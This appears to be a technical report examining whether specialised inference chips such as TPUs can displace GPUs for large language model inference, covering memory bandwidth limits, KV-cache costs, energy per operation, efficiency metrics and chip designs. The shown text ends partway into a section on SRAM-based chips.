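# Whether specialised chips can displace GPUs for neural network inference, and what switching costs

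## What limits a chip that runs a neural network?

A neural network is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a recipe for combining them with an input to get an output. Training sets the weights. Inference means running the finished network, for example to answer a question, summarise a document or write code. A developer trains a model once or a few times, but every request requires inference. According to Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, the cost of inference now determines whether a model is economically viable.

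Most inference runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), programmable chips originally designed for drawing images. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) quotes an estimate that GPUs bring in roughly 80% of all AI chip revenue. Nvidia accounts for most of that. The alternative is a specialised chip, often called an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), which trades some of the GPU's generality for efficiency. Some specialised chips, such as Google's Tensor Processing Units, handle both training and inference, while others handle only inference.

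Whether specialised chips can displace GPUs depends first on what limits a chip when it runs a model. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, the limit is usually how fast the chip can fetch numbers from memory, rather than how fast it can do arithmetic.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a user sends a chatbot a question 1,000 tokens long, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Software converts each token into a list of numbers, which passes through the model's layers. Meta's Llama 3 70B, for example, has 80 layers. In each layer, the chip multiplies the lists by matrices of weights. Each layer also has a step called attention, which adds information from earlier tokens to each token's list. Each token has a "key", which the chip compares with later tokens to measure its relevance to them, and a "value", which contains the information to pass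 on.

The chip can process all 1,000 tokens of the question at once, because it has them all from the start. This phase is called prefill. It ends with a probability for every token that might come next, and the software picks one as the first token of the answer. The next phase, decode, generates the rest of the answer one token at a time. Each new token has to go through all 80 layers to produce the next, so no step can begin until the previous one has finished.

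The software stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in the KV cache so that the chip does not have to recompute them at every step. The cache grows by one entry per layer with each token, and the chip has to read all of it to generate each new token.

A model with 70 billion weights needs about 140 billion operations per token in both prefill and decode, because each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. But decode needs much more memory traffic per token, because the chip fetches a matrix of weights for every token, whereas in prefill it fetches the matrix once for 1,000 tokens. For Alibaba's Qwen3 model, *FengHuang* (2025) puts the number of bytes moved per calculation about 100 times higher in decode than in prefill.

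Operators recover much of this loss by batching. A server runs the decode steps for many users' requests together, so each weight it fetches is used for all of them. The KV cache can't be shared this way, because every conversation has its own.

### The chips and their memory

Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* describes an Nvidia GPU as a hundred or more copies of one processing core, a deep hierarchy of memories to supply the cores with data, and just enough control circuitry to manage thousands of threads at once. Since 2017 the cores have included units for matrix multiplication, which do most of the computation in a neural network. The same chip trains and serves models, renders graphics and runs scientific simulations, and programmers write software for it using CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform.

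The weights of a large model are stored in High Bandwidth Memory (HBM), which is ordinary memory (DRAM) stacked up to 16 layers high right beside the processor. One stack delivered 128 gigabytes a second in 2013, and a stack of HBM4, the 2026 generation, delivers about 2 terabytes a second. NVIDIA's newest GPU, Rubin, has 288 gigabytes of HBM with 19.2 terabytes a second of bandwidth.

The other kind of memory, SRAM, is on the processor chip itself. It is much faster but holds much less. The Groq 3 LPU, an inference chip that Nvidia sells alongside its GPUs, has 500 megabytes of SRAM with a bandwidth of 150 terabytes a second, according to the hardware news site Wccftech. That is nearly eight times Rubin's bandwidth, with less than a five-hundredth of its capacity. A model whose weights take up 70 gigabytes would need 140 of these chips just to hold them.

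HBM has improved more slowly than the processors it feeds. Ma and Patterson calculate that between 2012 and 2022 the 64-bit arithmetic performance of Nvidia's GPUs grew 80-fold, while their memory bandwidth grew only 17-fold. HBM's price per gigabyte also rose 35% from 2023 to 2025, while standard memory got cheaper over a similar period. The International Energy Agency, which Patel and Singh cite, expects an HBM shortage that began in 2025 to last at least until the end of 2027.

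### The roofline rule

A simple rule connects arithmetic and memory. Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008), in *Roofline*, proposed it to help programmers see why their code ran slowly on the multicore processors of the time:

attainable speed = the lesser of (peak arithmetic) and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

Arithmetic intensity is the number of calculations a chip does for each byte it moves from memory. On a graph of speed against intensity, the chip's maximum speed rises with intensity and then levels off. A task on the rising part is memory bound, so faster arithmetic would not speed it up, while a task on the flat part is compute bound. The two parts meet at what Williams and colleagues call the ridge point, the lowest intensity at which a task can reach the chip's full arithmetic speed.

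"Roofline: An Insightful Visual Performance Model for Multicore Architectures" compares two AMD processors with the same memory bandwidth. The newer one had four times the arithmetic throughput of the older, so the ridge point, the number of operations per byte a program needs to reach peak arithmetic speed, rose from 1.0 to 4.4. Programs that did fewer than 1.0 operations per byte gained nothing from the upgrade.

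One example is a dense model (one that uses all its weights for every token) with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, running on a chip with 8 terabytes a second of bandwidth and 4.5 petaflops, or 4.5 million billion operations a second. These are the figures for one NVIDIA B200 GPU, based on NVIDIA's (2026) datasheet for a server with eight of them, which lists totals of 64 terabytes a second and 36 petaflops of 8-bit arithmetic. The later B300 has the same two figures, according to *NVIDIA B300*, a data page from the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis.

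Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, writes the time for one decode step as the greater of two times:

- reading the weights: 70 gigabytes ÷ 8 terabytes a second = 8.75 milliseconds
- arithmetic: 140 billion operations × the number of users in the batch ÷ 4.5 petaflops = 0.031 milliseconds per user

With one user, the chip takes 8.75 milliseconds to fetch the weights for each token and 0.031 milliseconds to compute with them. Fetching limits the user to about 114 tokens a second, whereas arithmetic alone would allow about 32,000. The intensity is 2 operations per byte and the chip's ridge point is about 560, so more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity is idle.

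Each additional user adds arithmetic but doesn't require the chip to read more weights. The arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights when the batch reaches about 280 users. Erdil's formula gives this batch size as bytes per weight times peak arithmetic rate, divided by twice the memory bandwidth. At that size, users still each get 114 tokens a second, and the chip produces 32,000 a second in total. A larger batch slows every user down without increasing the total.

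Arithmetic, rather than memory bandwidth, limits prefill. Processing the 1,000-token question takes about 31 milliseconds of arithmetic, while generating a 500-token answer takes more than four seconds when the chip serves only one user.

Rubin, the newest GPU, has 19.2 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth and 17.5 petaflops of compute at the same precision. It would serve a single user at up to 274 tokens a second, and its balance point is a batch of about 456. It has more bandwidth and compute than the earlier GPU, but it needs an even larger batch to keep it busy. The Groq 3 LPU has 150 terabytes a second and 1.2 petaflops, which puts its ridge point at 8 operations per byte, so a batch of four would be enough to keep it busy.

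All these figures are upper bounds. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) describes a way to score how close real software comes to them when serving one user. The score is the time that bandwidth alone would require divided by the median time of 30 measured decode steps.

An operator who wants more speed for one user can also split the model over several chips, each of which reads only its share of the weights. But the chips must then exchange results several times in every layer, and each exchange adds delay. Erdil works this out for Llama 3 70B at two bytes per weight on the H100, an Nvidia GPU from 2022. One H100 could read the weights about 24 times a second if they fitted in its memory. Speed peaks at 234 tokens a second with 26 chips, well short of the roughly 620 that perfect scaling would give. At that point communication takes more than half of each step, and adding more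 chips slows generation. In 2024 the fastest commercial service running this model on Nvidia hardware delivered about 150 tokens a second, so the simple theory was right to within a factor of two. Erdil concludes that for inference at scale the delay in passing messages between chips is a bigger constraint than memory bandwidth. That qualifies the usual emphasis on memory bandwidth, at least for operators who prioritise speed. Ma and Patterson likewise list memory and interconnect delay as the two main problems of decode.

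### What the KV cache changes

The worked example left out the KV cache, which is reasonable only for very short conversations. Reiner Pope, who runs the chip startup MatX, includes it in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The math behind how LLMs are trained and served* (2026). In each step, the chip must then read the weights and the cache for every user in the batch. The size of each user's cache in bytes is the length of that user's context times the cache bytes per token.

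For Llama 3 70B, with the cache at two bytes per number, Patel and Singh put this second term at 1.3 gigabytes for a context of 4,096 tokens and 42.9 gigabytes for one of 128,000. With the longer context, a single user's speed drops from 114 tokens a second to about 71.

The effect on batching is worse. A batch of 280 users with 4,096 tokens each would need about 376 gigabytes of cache, but a B300 has only 268 gigabytes of usable memory in total. Even with unlimited memory, the batch would not bring the chip to its balance point, because each new user adds memory reads as well as arithmetic. A derivation in *WaveFront Decoding* (2026) shows that when users do not share a cache, arithmetic intensity approaches a ceiling as the batch grows, and that this ceiling falls as contexts get longer. For the model and chip in the example, the ceiling at 4,096 tokens is about 112 operations per byte,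 well below the 560 that the chip needs. Beyond roughly 770 tokens of context, no batch is large enough to use all of the chip's arithmetic capacity.

Real contexts are much longer than that. SemiAnalysis built a benchmark from recordings of its own staff's sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that the median request in one set of tests had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output. In the 70-billion-parameter example, a context of 88,000 tokens needs about 29 gigabytes of cache. Six such users fit on a B300, and each would get about 33 tokens a second. The total would be about 200 tokens a second, compared with a roofline of 32,000 without a cache.

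These sessions also show why operators work hard to keep old caches. Processing 88,000 tokens from scratch would take the chip at least 2.7 seconds, not counting the arithmetic of attention. But nearly all of the input in a long session repeats what came before, and if the keys and values for those repeated tokens are still in memory, the chip can skip most of the prefill.

Model designers have responded with forms of attention that need a smaller cache. They have also moved towards mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many parts for each token. These models need a larger batch before arithmetic takes as long as reading memory. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, uses 49 billion of its roughly 1.6 trillion parameters per token. The requests in a large batch together use nearly all the parts, so the chips must read almost all the weights while doing about a thirty-third of the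 arithmetic needed if every token used every parameter. At one byte per weight on the same GPUs, balancing the two would take a batch of about 9,000.

### Measuring efficiency

Buyers of inference chips use several measures, and they pull against each other.

Interactivity is the number of tokens per second that one user receives. Time to first token is the wait before the answer starts, mainly prefill and any time in a queue. For agents working on live tasks, Quilici and colleagues expect nine in ten answers to start within a limit of between 0.2 and 5 seconds, depending on the application.

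The operator cares about total throughput across all users. Throughput per megawatt is that total, in tokens per second, divided by the megawatts of power used. The result depends on which power is counted. SemiAnalysis rates the B300 at 1.2 kilowatts for the chip alone and 1.9 kilowatts with its share of the host processor, network cards and cooling. Total cost of ownership is the purchase price plus the power, building and operating costs over the hardware's life. Dividing it by the hours of use gives a cost per chip-hour, which SemiAnalysis puts at $2.26 for a B300 run by one of the largest cloud companies. Dividing that by the millions of tokens produced in an hour gives the cost per million tokens.

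The figures below apply these rates to the example, with 4,096 tokens of context per user. They are roofline limits for decode on one B300, so actual results would be lower and costs higher.

| Users in the batch | Tokens/s for each user | Tokens/s in total | Tokens/s per megawatt | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 | 112 | 59,000 | $5.60 |
| 8 | 99 | 793 | 417,000 | $0.79 |
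| 32 | 71 | 2,270 | 1.2 million | $0.28 |
| 128 | 33 | 4,230 | 2.2 million | $0.15 |

Going from one user to eight raises total output sevenfold and cuts each user's speed by only 12%. Going from 32 users to 128 less than doubles the output and cuts each user's speed by more than half. This is because at 128 users, most of each step goes to reading caches, which users do not share.

A chip's speed and cost therefore depend on which point the operator chooses on the curve of total output against speed per user. Suppose a rival chip with the same price and power as the B300 produces 1,000 tokens a second in total and 99 for each user. It beats the B300 at that speed per user, where the GPU produces 793 in total, but it produces only a quarter as much as a B300 set up for 33 tokens a second per user. A seller could truthfully publish either comparison, but it is more useful to compare whole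 curves, or to compare the chips at the speed that a particular buyer's customers will pay for.

An operator tuning for throughput and interactivity can also lengthen the time to first token without noticing. Quilici and colleagues found configurations with high throughput and decent interactivity in which users waited far too long for the first token. One cause was a software setting that holds new prompts back until the server can form fuller batches. They have tried a combined measure that they call experimental, which divides the length of the answer by the total time from request to completion.

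Manufacturers' headline figures call for the same caution. NVIDIA advertises up to 10 times more tokens per megawatt for a rack of Rubin GPUs than for a rack of the previous generation, on one model. A Rubin GPU has 2.4 times the bandwidth of a B200 and 3.9 times the arithmetic throughput. Much of a tenfold gain must therefore come from something else, such as networking, software or the choice of an operating point where the older system performs badly.

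### Why power is scarce

Electricity is a small part of the cost of a token. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, the 1.9 kilowatts needed to run a B300 cost 19 cents an hour, out of a total of $2.26. But large operators struggle to get enough electricity. Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, and Patel and Singh report that the International Energy Agency projects about 950 by 2030, with consumption at AI-focused sites tripling. Quilici and colleagues call power on the ground "a critical constraint" and say the leading AI labs seem to find money much more easily than power.

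By NVIDIA's figures, a 100-megawatt site can power about 40,000 Rubin GPUs, and a larger budget can't add many more. The number of tokens the site can sell is therefore its power multiplied by throughput per megawatt, at the interactivity customers want. A chip with twice the throughput per megawatt doubles the site's output, so it may be worth buying even if each token costs somewhat more to produce.

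## How much can a chip gain by specialising?

To double throughput per megawatt, a chip has to produce each token with half the energy. Programmable processors look easy to improve on by that much, because many of them use far more energy fetching and decoding instructions than executing them.

### Energy that isn't arithmetic

To add two numbers, a processor first fetches an instruction, usually from a small on-chip memory, the instruction cache. It decodes the instruction, reads the two numbers from its registers (very small, very fast storage beside the arithmetic units), adds them and writes the result back. Slides from Stanford CS149 (2025), a course on parallel computing, list further steps in modern processors, such as translating memory addresses and breaking each instruction into smaller internal ones. Fast CPUs also predict which instructions will come next and start them early,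 discarding the work if the prediction was wrong.

The usual figures for these costs come from Mark Horowitz of Stanford University, who published them in 2014 for chips made with a 45-nanometre process. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, reprints them in the slides for a 2023 talk (Dally (2023), in *Hardware for Deep Learning*). In picojoules, or trillionths of a joule, they include:

- adding two 8-bit integers: 0.03
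- multiplying two 8-bit integers: 0.2
- multiplying two 32-bit floating-point numbers: 3.7
- reading 32 bits from a small on-chip memory: 5
- reading 32 bits from external DRAM: 640

Fetching a number from DRAM takes about 170 times as much energy as multiplying it. Newer manufacturing processes have reduced the energy needed, but Patel and Singh note that it has not fallen as fast for memory access as for arithmetic. Control also uses a lot of energy. Dally quotes a measurement of 250 picojoules per instruction on an ARM A-15, a fairly simple CPU, which is nearly 8,000 times the 0.032 picojoules needed for the 16-bit addition that the instruction might call for.

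In *Understanding Sources of Inefficiency in General-Purpose Chips*, Hameed, Qadeer and colleagues (2011) studied how much of the energy wasted by a general-purpose chip a designer can recover. They compressed high-definition video in the H.264 format on a chip with four general-purpose processors, which used 500 times as much energy per frame as a dedicated video encoder. They then customised the processors step by step. Techniques that help many programs, such as applying one instruction to several numbers at once, cut the energy roughly tenfold, but more than 90% of what remained was still overhead. Adding units built for the parts of this one algorithm, each able to carry out hundreds of operations per instruction, brought energy use within a factor of three of the dedicated encoder's. Most of the gap had therefore come from doing too little work per instruction, and the customised processors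 closed it while remaining able to run other programs.

### Google's first TPU

In 2013 Google projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, its data centres would have to double in size. So it set out to build a chip for neural network inference with ten times the performance of a GPU for the same cost. It had the first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) running in its data centres 15 months after starting.

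*In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes a chip with a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers, each holding one weight. In this arrangement, called a systolic array, inputs enter at the left and pass from cell to cell, so a single read from on-chip memory supplies 256 multiplications. The chip has about a dozen instructions, and one matrix instruction on a batch of 200 inputs triggers 13 million multiplications. Control circuits take up only 2% of the chip, which has no caches and does not try to predict which instructions or data it will need next.

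Google compared the TPU with the other chips in its data centres in 2015: an 18-core Intel Haswell CPU and Nvidia's K80, a card with two GPU chips. The tests used six Google applications that represented 95% of the company's neural network inference. On average, weighted by how much Google used each application, a TPU was 29 times as fast as a CPU and 15 times as fast as one of the K80's two chips. The TPU was no faster than the GPU on one speech and text model, but 60 times as fast on another network. The TPU server's performance per watt was 14 to 16 times the GPU server's, or 25 to 29 times if the host processor's power is left out.

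The comparison favoured the TPU in some respects. The TPU used 8-bit integers, while the K80 used 32-bit floating point. Jouppi and colleagues credit the simpler arithmetic for letting them fit 25 times as many multipliers on the chip. The CPU also used floating point. When the team rewrote one application to use 8-bit arithmetic on the CPU, it ran about 3.5 times faster. If all six applications had sped up that much, the TPU's advantage over the CPU in performance per watt, excluding the host, would have fallen from 41–83 times to 12–24 times.

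Response times also mattered, because one application had to answer 99% of requests within 7 milliseconds. To meet that limit, the K80 could batch only 16 requests, which held it to 37% of its top throughput, while the TPU could batch 200 and reach 80% of its own. This advantage did come from the design, because the TPU's simple control made its timing predictable.

Even then, memory was the main constraint. Four of the six applications were memory bound on the TPU, although the largest had only 100 million weights. In a model of the chip, quadrupling the memory bandwidth tripled average performance, while a faster clock barely changed it.

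### Tensor cores and the limit formula

Nvidia added matrix instructions to its GPUs in the same year Google published these results. The Volta generation's new instruction multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices and adds the product to a third, for a total of 128 operations. Nvidia calls the units that do this tensor cores. According to Peake, later generations added support for 8-bit integers (2018), skipping some zeros (2020), 8-bit floating point (2022) and 4-bit floating point (2024).

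According to Dally's slides, a GPU uses about 30 picojoules to fetch and decode an instruction and fetch its operands (all figures are scaled to a 45-nanometre process). The arithmetic in a single 16-bit multiply-add uses only 1.5 picojoules. A matrix instruction spreads the same 30-picojoule overhead over far more arithmetic.

How much could a specialised chip gain by removing that overhead entirely? If a fraction *f* of the energy can go, the remainder is 1 − *f*, and on the same power budget the chip can do at most this many times as much work:

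greatest gain = 1 ÷ (1 − *f*)

| GPU instruction | Arithmetic (pJ) | Overhead (pJ) | *f* | Greatest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit multiply-add | 1.5 | 30 | 95% | 21 times |
| Four multiply-adds | 6 | 30 | 83% | 6 times |
| 16-bit matrix multiply | 110 | 30 | 21% | 1.27 times |
| 8-bit matrix multiply | 160 | 30 | 16% | 1.19 times |

Dally gives the overheads as 2000%, 500%, 22% and 16%. The first two are percentages of the arithmetic and the last two appear to be percentages of the total, so the table gives all four as percentages of the total. In a lecture at the National University of Singapore (*NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*), Dally (2026) put the overhead in the GPUs Nvidia now ships at about 11%. A specialised chip can therefore gain at most 1.12 times by removing this overhead, whereas it could have gained 21 times before tensor cores.

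Matrix instructions also made it worthwhile to use numbers with fewer bits. On Horowitz's figures, a multiplication and addition take 4.6 picojoules in 32-bit floating point and about 0.3 in 8-bit integers. If each pair also carried 30 picojoules of instruction overhead, switching to 8 bits would save only an eighth of the total energy. When one instruction covers hundreds of operations, that overhead is spread across them, and the chip can get most of the fifteenfold reduction in arithmetic energy.

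These are Nvidia's own estimates, and they cover only instruction handling and operand fetches. One of Nvidia's research chips, a tiny inference accelerator, suggests that there is more to gain elsewhere. Dally (2023), in *Energy Efficiency and AI Hardware*, reports that it reaches 39 trillion 8-bit operations a second per watt, compared with about 2.9 trillion for an H100 GPU, based on the H100's peak speed and rated power. But the research chip achieved this at 0.46 volts, with half its inputs set to zero, and without the external memory and network links that an H100 has to power. Energy rises with the square of the voltage, and Dally estimates that running at about 0.5 volts takes a quarter of the energy needed at 1 volt and half of that needed at 0.7. Lower voltage also slows the circuits, so a designer needs more silicon for the same speed. GPU makers can also use more silicon at a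 lower voltage to save energy.

### The accelerator wall

If GPUs have already taken most of the gain from matrix units, specialised chips need another source of improvement. In *The Accelerator Wall* (2019), Adi Fuchs and David Wentzlaff of Princeton University were sceptical that such chips could find one. They used the datasheets of thousands of chips to separate the improvements due to better transistors from those due to better design. They argued that moving a task to specialised hardware brings a large gain once, because designers can arrange the available transistors to suit the task. After that, fewer and fewer better arrangements remain and progress depends on getting more and better transistors, so specialised chips reach a limit as transistor progress slows.

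Progress in chip manufacturing has slowed. Hennessy (2026) shows in *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI* that the time between manufacturing generations is growing. Dally said in the 2026 lecture that moving from a 28-nanometre to a 4-nanometre process had improved GPU performance per watt only threefold.

Later chips allow a rough test of the rest of the argument. The table shows each chip's peak arithmetic speed divided by its rated power. The figures are for 8-bit arithmetic without skipping zeros, except the K80's, which is for 32-bit.

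| Chip | Year in use | Peak (trillion operations/s) | Power (watts) | Trillion operations/s per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K80, one of two chips | 2015 | 2.8 | 150 | 0.02 |
| First TPU | 2015 | 92 | 75 | 1.2 |
| H100 | 2022 | 2,000 | 700 | 2.9 |
| B300 | 2025 | 4,500 | 1,200 | 3.8 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 17,500 | 2,500 | 7.0 |

Specialising for 8-bit matrix multiplication brought a more than 60-fold gain between two chips made with the same generation of transistors. Over the next ten years the figure rose about threefold, which Dally attributes to the manufacturing process. Fuchs and Wentzlaff would have predicted both results, but Rubin fits less well. Its power figure is its share of a whole 100-megawatt site, so the chip alone must do better than 7.0, and one more manufacturing generation is unlikely to explain at least a near doubling.

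The table also understates what GPUs gained for inference. An H100 has a hundred times the TPU's memory bandwidth and uses some of its 700 watts to supply it. The table also omits the move to smaller number formats. In the lecture, Dally broke down a 5,000-fold rise in the peak speed of Nvidia's GPUs over 12 years. Smaller number formats contributed a factor of 32, the manufacturing process 3, skipping zeros 2, and putting two chips in one package 2. That leaves a factor of about 13 for more complex instructions.

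"Once" was too pessimistic, because designers found several separate gains, but each has a limit. Instruction overhead can't fall much below 11%, and number formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 4. Dally expects formats below 4 bits, though he expects them to be harder than the earlier steps, and sees "room for a bunch of doublings". None of these gains is exclusive to specialised chips, and GPUs have made all of them so far.

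### The larger saving is in memory

For decode, the energy used by arithmetic hardly matters unless the batch is large. Dally puts reading one bit from a GPU's stacked memory at about 5 picojoules, and a 48-millimetre round trip across the GPU at another 4.8. Delivering a one-byte weight therefore takes about 78 picojoules, compared with 0.3 for the multiplication and addition that use it. With one user, eliminating the arithmetic energy entirely would save less than half a percent of the total. With 280 users, the number that would balance the chip in the earlier example, arithmetic takes about half the energy, but removing the instruction overhead would raise efficiency by only about 6%.

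Reducing the distance that data travels is a better target. If a designer could eliminate the trip across the GPU, *f* would be 49% and the maximum gain would be nearly twofold. These estimates leave out idle power and data movement between chips, so they can help set priorities but can't predict actual gains.

More bandwidth also raises speed directly. In Dally's slides, a hypothetical Nvidia Hopper GPU with ten times the memory bandwidth runs a 20-billion-parameter model 3.6 times as fast as an actual Hopper with large batches, and 8.9 times as fast when each token has to arrive within 20 milliseconds. Removing instruction overhead could not produce gains close to these.

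Ma and Patterson, both at Google, reach a similar conclusion about where designers should look. They wrote in January 2026 that nobody had yet designed a GPU or TPU solely for language model inference. The standard design is a chip as large as the factory can print, filled with arithmetic units, surrounded by HBM and connected by networks built for bandwidth. They call this design a mismatch for decode.

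Adding more HBM is expensive. Its price per unit of bandwidth has risen as fast as its price per gigabyte, because taller stacks are harder to make. For ordinary DDR4 memory, the price of bandwidth fell by more than half from 2022 to 2025. All memory prices then surged in 2026, but Ma and Patterson expect HBM and DDR4 prices to keep diverging in the long run. The capacity of DRAM chips is also growing more slowly. A fourfold increase used to take three to six years, and the latest will take more than ten. Instead of adding more HBM, Ma and Patterson recommend four lines of research.

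**High bandwidth flash** stacks flash memory, the kind used in solid-state drives, in the way that HBM stacks DRAM. A stack would hold 512 gigabytes and deliver 1.6 terabytes a second, while the HBM4 stack used for comparison holds 48 gigabytes at the same bandwidth. The weights of a very large model would fit on far fewer chips, which would exchange less data over the network. But flash wears out with repeated writing, takes microseconds to respond and delivers data in blocks of about 4 kilobytes. It suits weights, which don't change during inference, but not the KV cache, which grows with every token. It may also need up to twice the power of HBM for the same bandwidth, so the saving would have to come from using fewer chips.

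Processing near memory puts small processors close to the memory, on separate chips. Ma and Patterson estimate that this gives two to five times the usual bandwidth per watt. Putting the processors inside the memory chips could give five to ten times, but they advise against it for data centres. Software would have to cut a model into pieces of 32 to 64 megabytes that rarely need to communicate, whereas processors outside the memory can work with pieces about a thousand times larger. Circuits made in a memory factory are also slower and less efficient. Patel and Singh are more hopeful about processing in memory and call it the most promising near-term answer. Part of the disagreement may be over terminology, since Ma and Patterson complain that many papers use "processing in memory" for both approaches.

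**Stacking memory and logic** is a form of processing near memory that uses thousands of vertical connections instead of wires along the chip's edge. Designers could put arithmetic circuits in the bottom layer of an HBM stack. This would keep the same bandwidth but shorten the path, cutting power by a factor of two to three, roughly in line with Dally's distances. A custom stack with more connections could also raise the bandwidth. The main difficulty is heat, because a stack has less surface to cool, but decode needs so little arithmetic that the circuits could run slowly and at low voltage.

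**Low-latency networks** would shorten the delays when many chips share a model. Training networks are designed for high bandwidth because training sends large messages, but decode sends small ones often. Network designers could connect chips with fewer hops, even if that reduced bandwidth, and have the switches add up results on the way, as some of Nvidia's already do. Ma and Patterson even suggest that a chip could use an old or made-up result when a message is late, if the answers stay good enough.

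The paper gives rough estimates for these four ideas but doesn't measure a complete system. None of the ideas requires a chip to give up programmability, and Nvidia is pursuing the same target. In the Singapore lecture, Dally said that Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs deliver around 250 tokens a second to one user and that the company wants 2,500 to 5,000, which will require more effective memory bandwidth and shorter delays.

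## How do specialised inference chips work?

Specialised inference chips differ most in where they keep the model's weights. Some use HBM, some use SRAM, some use both, and others do the arithmetic inside the memory.

### Weights in HBM, with large matrix units

Google's TPU 8i, announced in April 2026, keeps the weights in 288 gigabytes of HBM, as much as Nvidia's Rubin GPU has. It differs from a GPU mainly in how it multiplies matrices. An H100 GPU has 528 small tensor cores, while Ironwood, the TPU generation before the 8i, has four systolic arrays of 256 by 256 cells (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026, *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*).

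Each cell in a systolic array can multiply two numbers and add a third. Suppose the array has only two rows and two columns, and the weights are 2 and 1 in the top row and 3 and 4 in the bottom row. The chip first loads one weight into each cell, where it stays, so engineers call the design weight-stationary. The chip then feeds in the numbers for one token, say 5 and 6, from the left:

1. The 5 enters the top-left cell, which multiplies it by 2 and sends 10 down. The 5 moves on to the right.
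2. The 6 enters the bottom-left cell, which multiplies it by 3, adds the 10 from above and sends out 28. At the same time, the top-right cell multiplies the 5 by 1 and sends 5 down.
3. The bottom-right cell multiplies the 6 by 4, adds the 5 and sends out 29.

The outputs are the two sums in the matrix product, 5×2 + 6×3 and 5×1 + 6×4. The next token can follow one step behind the first, so a steady stream of tokens keeps all the cells busy. The intermediate sums don't go back to memory, and the chip can load the next block of weights while it uses the current one. How To Scale Your Model's *How to Think About TPUs* explains that the array therefore pauses only at the start.

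The rest of the chip is simple. The compiler schedules in advance when each block of data is copied from HBM into SRAM, whereas a GPU relies partly on caches, which fill as the program runs. In one TPU generation, a single control core directs 2,048 general arithmetic units and four systolic arrays. This simplicity saves energy on control, but it makes the chip poor at work in which the next step depends on the data.

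Google's 8i chip is for inference, and its 8t is for training. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) lists the 8i at 8.6 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth and 10.1 petaflops of 4-bit arithmetic, compared with 6.5 terabytes a second and 12.6 petaflops for the 8t. The 8i therefore has about 64% more bandwidth per unit of arithmetic than the 8t, but a Rubin GPU has more than twice the 8i's bandwidth.

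Google also tried to reduce the delays when many chips share a model. Earlier TPUs were connected in a torus, a three-dimensional grid in which the ends of each row are joined to form a ring. In a torus of 8 by 8 by 16 chips, a message may have to travel halfway round a ring in each dimension, which takes 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops. The 8i's network, Boardfly, connects boards of four chips into groups of eight boards, with direct links between up to 36 groups. No message needs more than seven hops. A separate unit on the 8i adds up partial results from the chip's cores, which Google says cuts the delay of that step by a factor of five.

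The 8i has 384 megabytes of SRAM, three times as much as Ironwood. Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* says the company sized the SRAM for the KV cache of reasoning models. But for Llama 3 70B, with the cache at two bytes per number, one chip's SRAM can hold only about 1,200 tokens. It would take 64 chips to hold 75,000 tokens, so the benefit depends on splitting the model across many chips or using a model with a much smaller cache.

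### Matrices that don't fit the array

A systolic array runs at full speed only if the weights fill it and enough tokens pass through before the weights change. Larger arrays use each number more often, which saves energy and bandwidth, but they are harder to fill. Google's Norrie and Patil (2020) compared one array of 256 by 256 cells with four of 128 by 128, which have the same total number of cells. The smaller arrays did half as many operations for each number read, but their utilisation was 1.6 times as high. Arrays of 64 by 64 raised utilisation only to 1.7 times that of the largest array. Google used 128-by-128 arrays for several generations before returning to 256 by 256.

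*TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) shows how the choice of model affects how much of a chip's array can be used. Attention works in parallel units called heads, and each head in Llama 3 8B uses lists of 128 numbers. On an array 256 cells wide, the compiler fills the other half with zeros, so the attention multiplications can use at most 50% of the array. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss has heads of 64, which lowers the limit to 25%. A GPU multiplies in small tiles, so it loses almost no capacity on the same shapes.

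Padding can also waste memory. In one TPU attention program, it left half of every cache block empty when a model had a single key-value head on each device. A new layout doubled the usable cache. With 128 concurrent requests, it raised throughput by 16.5% and cut the median wait for the first token by 95%, because requests no longer queued for cache space.

With small batches, the array can spend most of its time loading weights. If the chip loads one row of weights per step, filling a 256-row array takes 256 steps. With eight users, only eight tokens then pass through, so the cells do useful work about 3% of the time. *A Shape-Adaptive Architecture with Disaggregated Quantization for Efficient LLM Serving* (2026) calls decode "dimensionally mismatched" to such arrays. *SISA* (2026) proposes an array that can split into horizontal slabs for small batches and rejoin for large ones.

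GPUs have this problem too. The Hopper generation's matrix instruction handles 64 rows at a time, so one user's token uses only 1/64 of its capacity. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) reports that four of a model's matrix multiplications used an average of 92% of the GPU's peak arithmetic throughput in prefill and 7.9% in decode. In both kinds of chip, idle multipliers add little time while the chip is waiting for weights from HBM. They slow the chip more in prefill and large batches, where arithmetic limits speed, and they always take up chip area.

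Amazon's Trainium chips also combine HBM with 128-by-128 weight-stationary arrays. OpenAI's Jalapeño has a similar array that handles smaller shapes. Microsoft's Maia 200 has the same general design, with 216 gigabytes of HBM and 272 megabytes of SRAM. Meta first designed its MTIA chips to rank posts and advertisements. The second generation used 128 gigabytes of ordinary low-power memory, which at about 0.2 terabytes a second would take a third of a second to read 70 gigabytes of weights. Later versions use HBM.

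### Weights in SRAM

Nvidia now sells processors from Groq, whose chip keeps the weights in SRAM next to the arithmetic units and has no HBM. The compiler schedules everything the chip does.

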